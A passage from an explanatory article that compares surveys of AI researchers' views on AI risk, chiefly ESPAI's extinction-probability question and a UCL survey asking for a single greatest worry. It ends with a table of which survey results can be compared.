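Worries varied so widely that only about a tenth of respondents named the most common one. Some answers close to ESPAI's questions also fell into other categories, including "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, 8.4% of respondents mentioned something close to what ESPAI asks about.

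That is still far below 51%, but the two surveys measure different things. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually leave humanity permanently powerless, and a 95% chance that fake videos will disrupt an election in the next few years. She could honestly answer "10%" to ESPAI and "misinformation" to the UCL survey. When asked for one worry, people may choose a danger because it's near, because it's almost certain, or because they could do something about it.

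If both surveys had covered the same people, at least 42.6% of them would have given a 10% chance or more while naming some other worry, which is more than four in five of those who saw such a risk. The Cybernews poll found a similar combination within a single sample. More than 40% of respondents gave an AI catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but only 20.4% named misaligned AI as the greatest danger of the next ten years, while 37.9% named human misuse and 28.2% named effects on society such as concentrated power.

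Malicious use can lead to catastrophe. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might mention the terrorists but not the possible death toll. Still, it would be wrong to assume that everyone in that category worries about extinction. One respondent whom O'Donovan and colleagues quote as an example of the category explicitly dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI going rogue.

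The Delphi experts' worries didn't match their estimates of harm either. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although it was only twentieth in expected severity. They rated competition between developers among the most severe risks, but it wasn't among the five they chose most often.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The result is too narrow to support that answer, because people can be concerned about more than one thing. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group mentioned control or alignment.

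O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for asking experts for the probability of extinction, which they say reveals little about the variety of experts' opinions and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. ESPAI's answers do show a great deal of disagreement, ranging from 0% to 100%, and it asks separately about dangers such as misinformation. But it can't show what researchers would have brought up unprompted. The UCL survey can't show how likely researchers thought extinction was if they didn't mention it, since they might have put it at 0% or at 30%.

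There is no UCL survey from before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the 3.4% whether existential risk became a more common worry. A repeat survey with as many answers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.4% to 4.6%.

### Which results can be compared

| Pair of results | Main differences | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI extinction question, 2022 and later rounds | Venues and response rates | Yes, with a small sample in 2022 |
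| Michael and colleagues, 2022, and any ESPAI round | Share who find a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible; probability of extinction or disempowerment | No |
| Tournament's AI specialists, 2022, and ESPAI 100-year question, 2023 | Only ESPAI counts disempowerment; different kinds of expert | Only roughly |
| Bensinger's safety researchers, 2021, and ESPAI, 2023 | Much broader event; respondents already worked on AI risk | No |
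| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021, and any ESPAI round | Probabilities of different routes, assuming a catastrophe | No |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024, and ESPAI, 2024 | Greatest worry; probability | No, but both can be true |
| Pew, 2024, and Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Samples and probably answer options; neither result concerns catastrophe | Only roughly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 and 2026 | Same people and question, but only on the size of AI's impact | Yes, but not for catastrophe |
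| Saeri and colleagues, 2025, and ESPAI, 2024 | A million deaths or $100 billion by 2030; extinction or disempowerment at any time | No |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025, and the tournament, 2022 | A million deaths or $100 billion; 800 million deaths | No |
| Cybernews, 2026, and ESPAI, 2024 | 103 respondents; a catastrophe this century instead of extinction or disempowerment | No |
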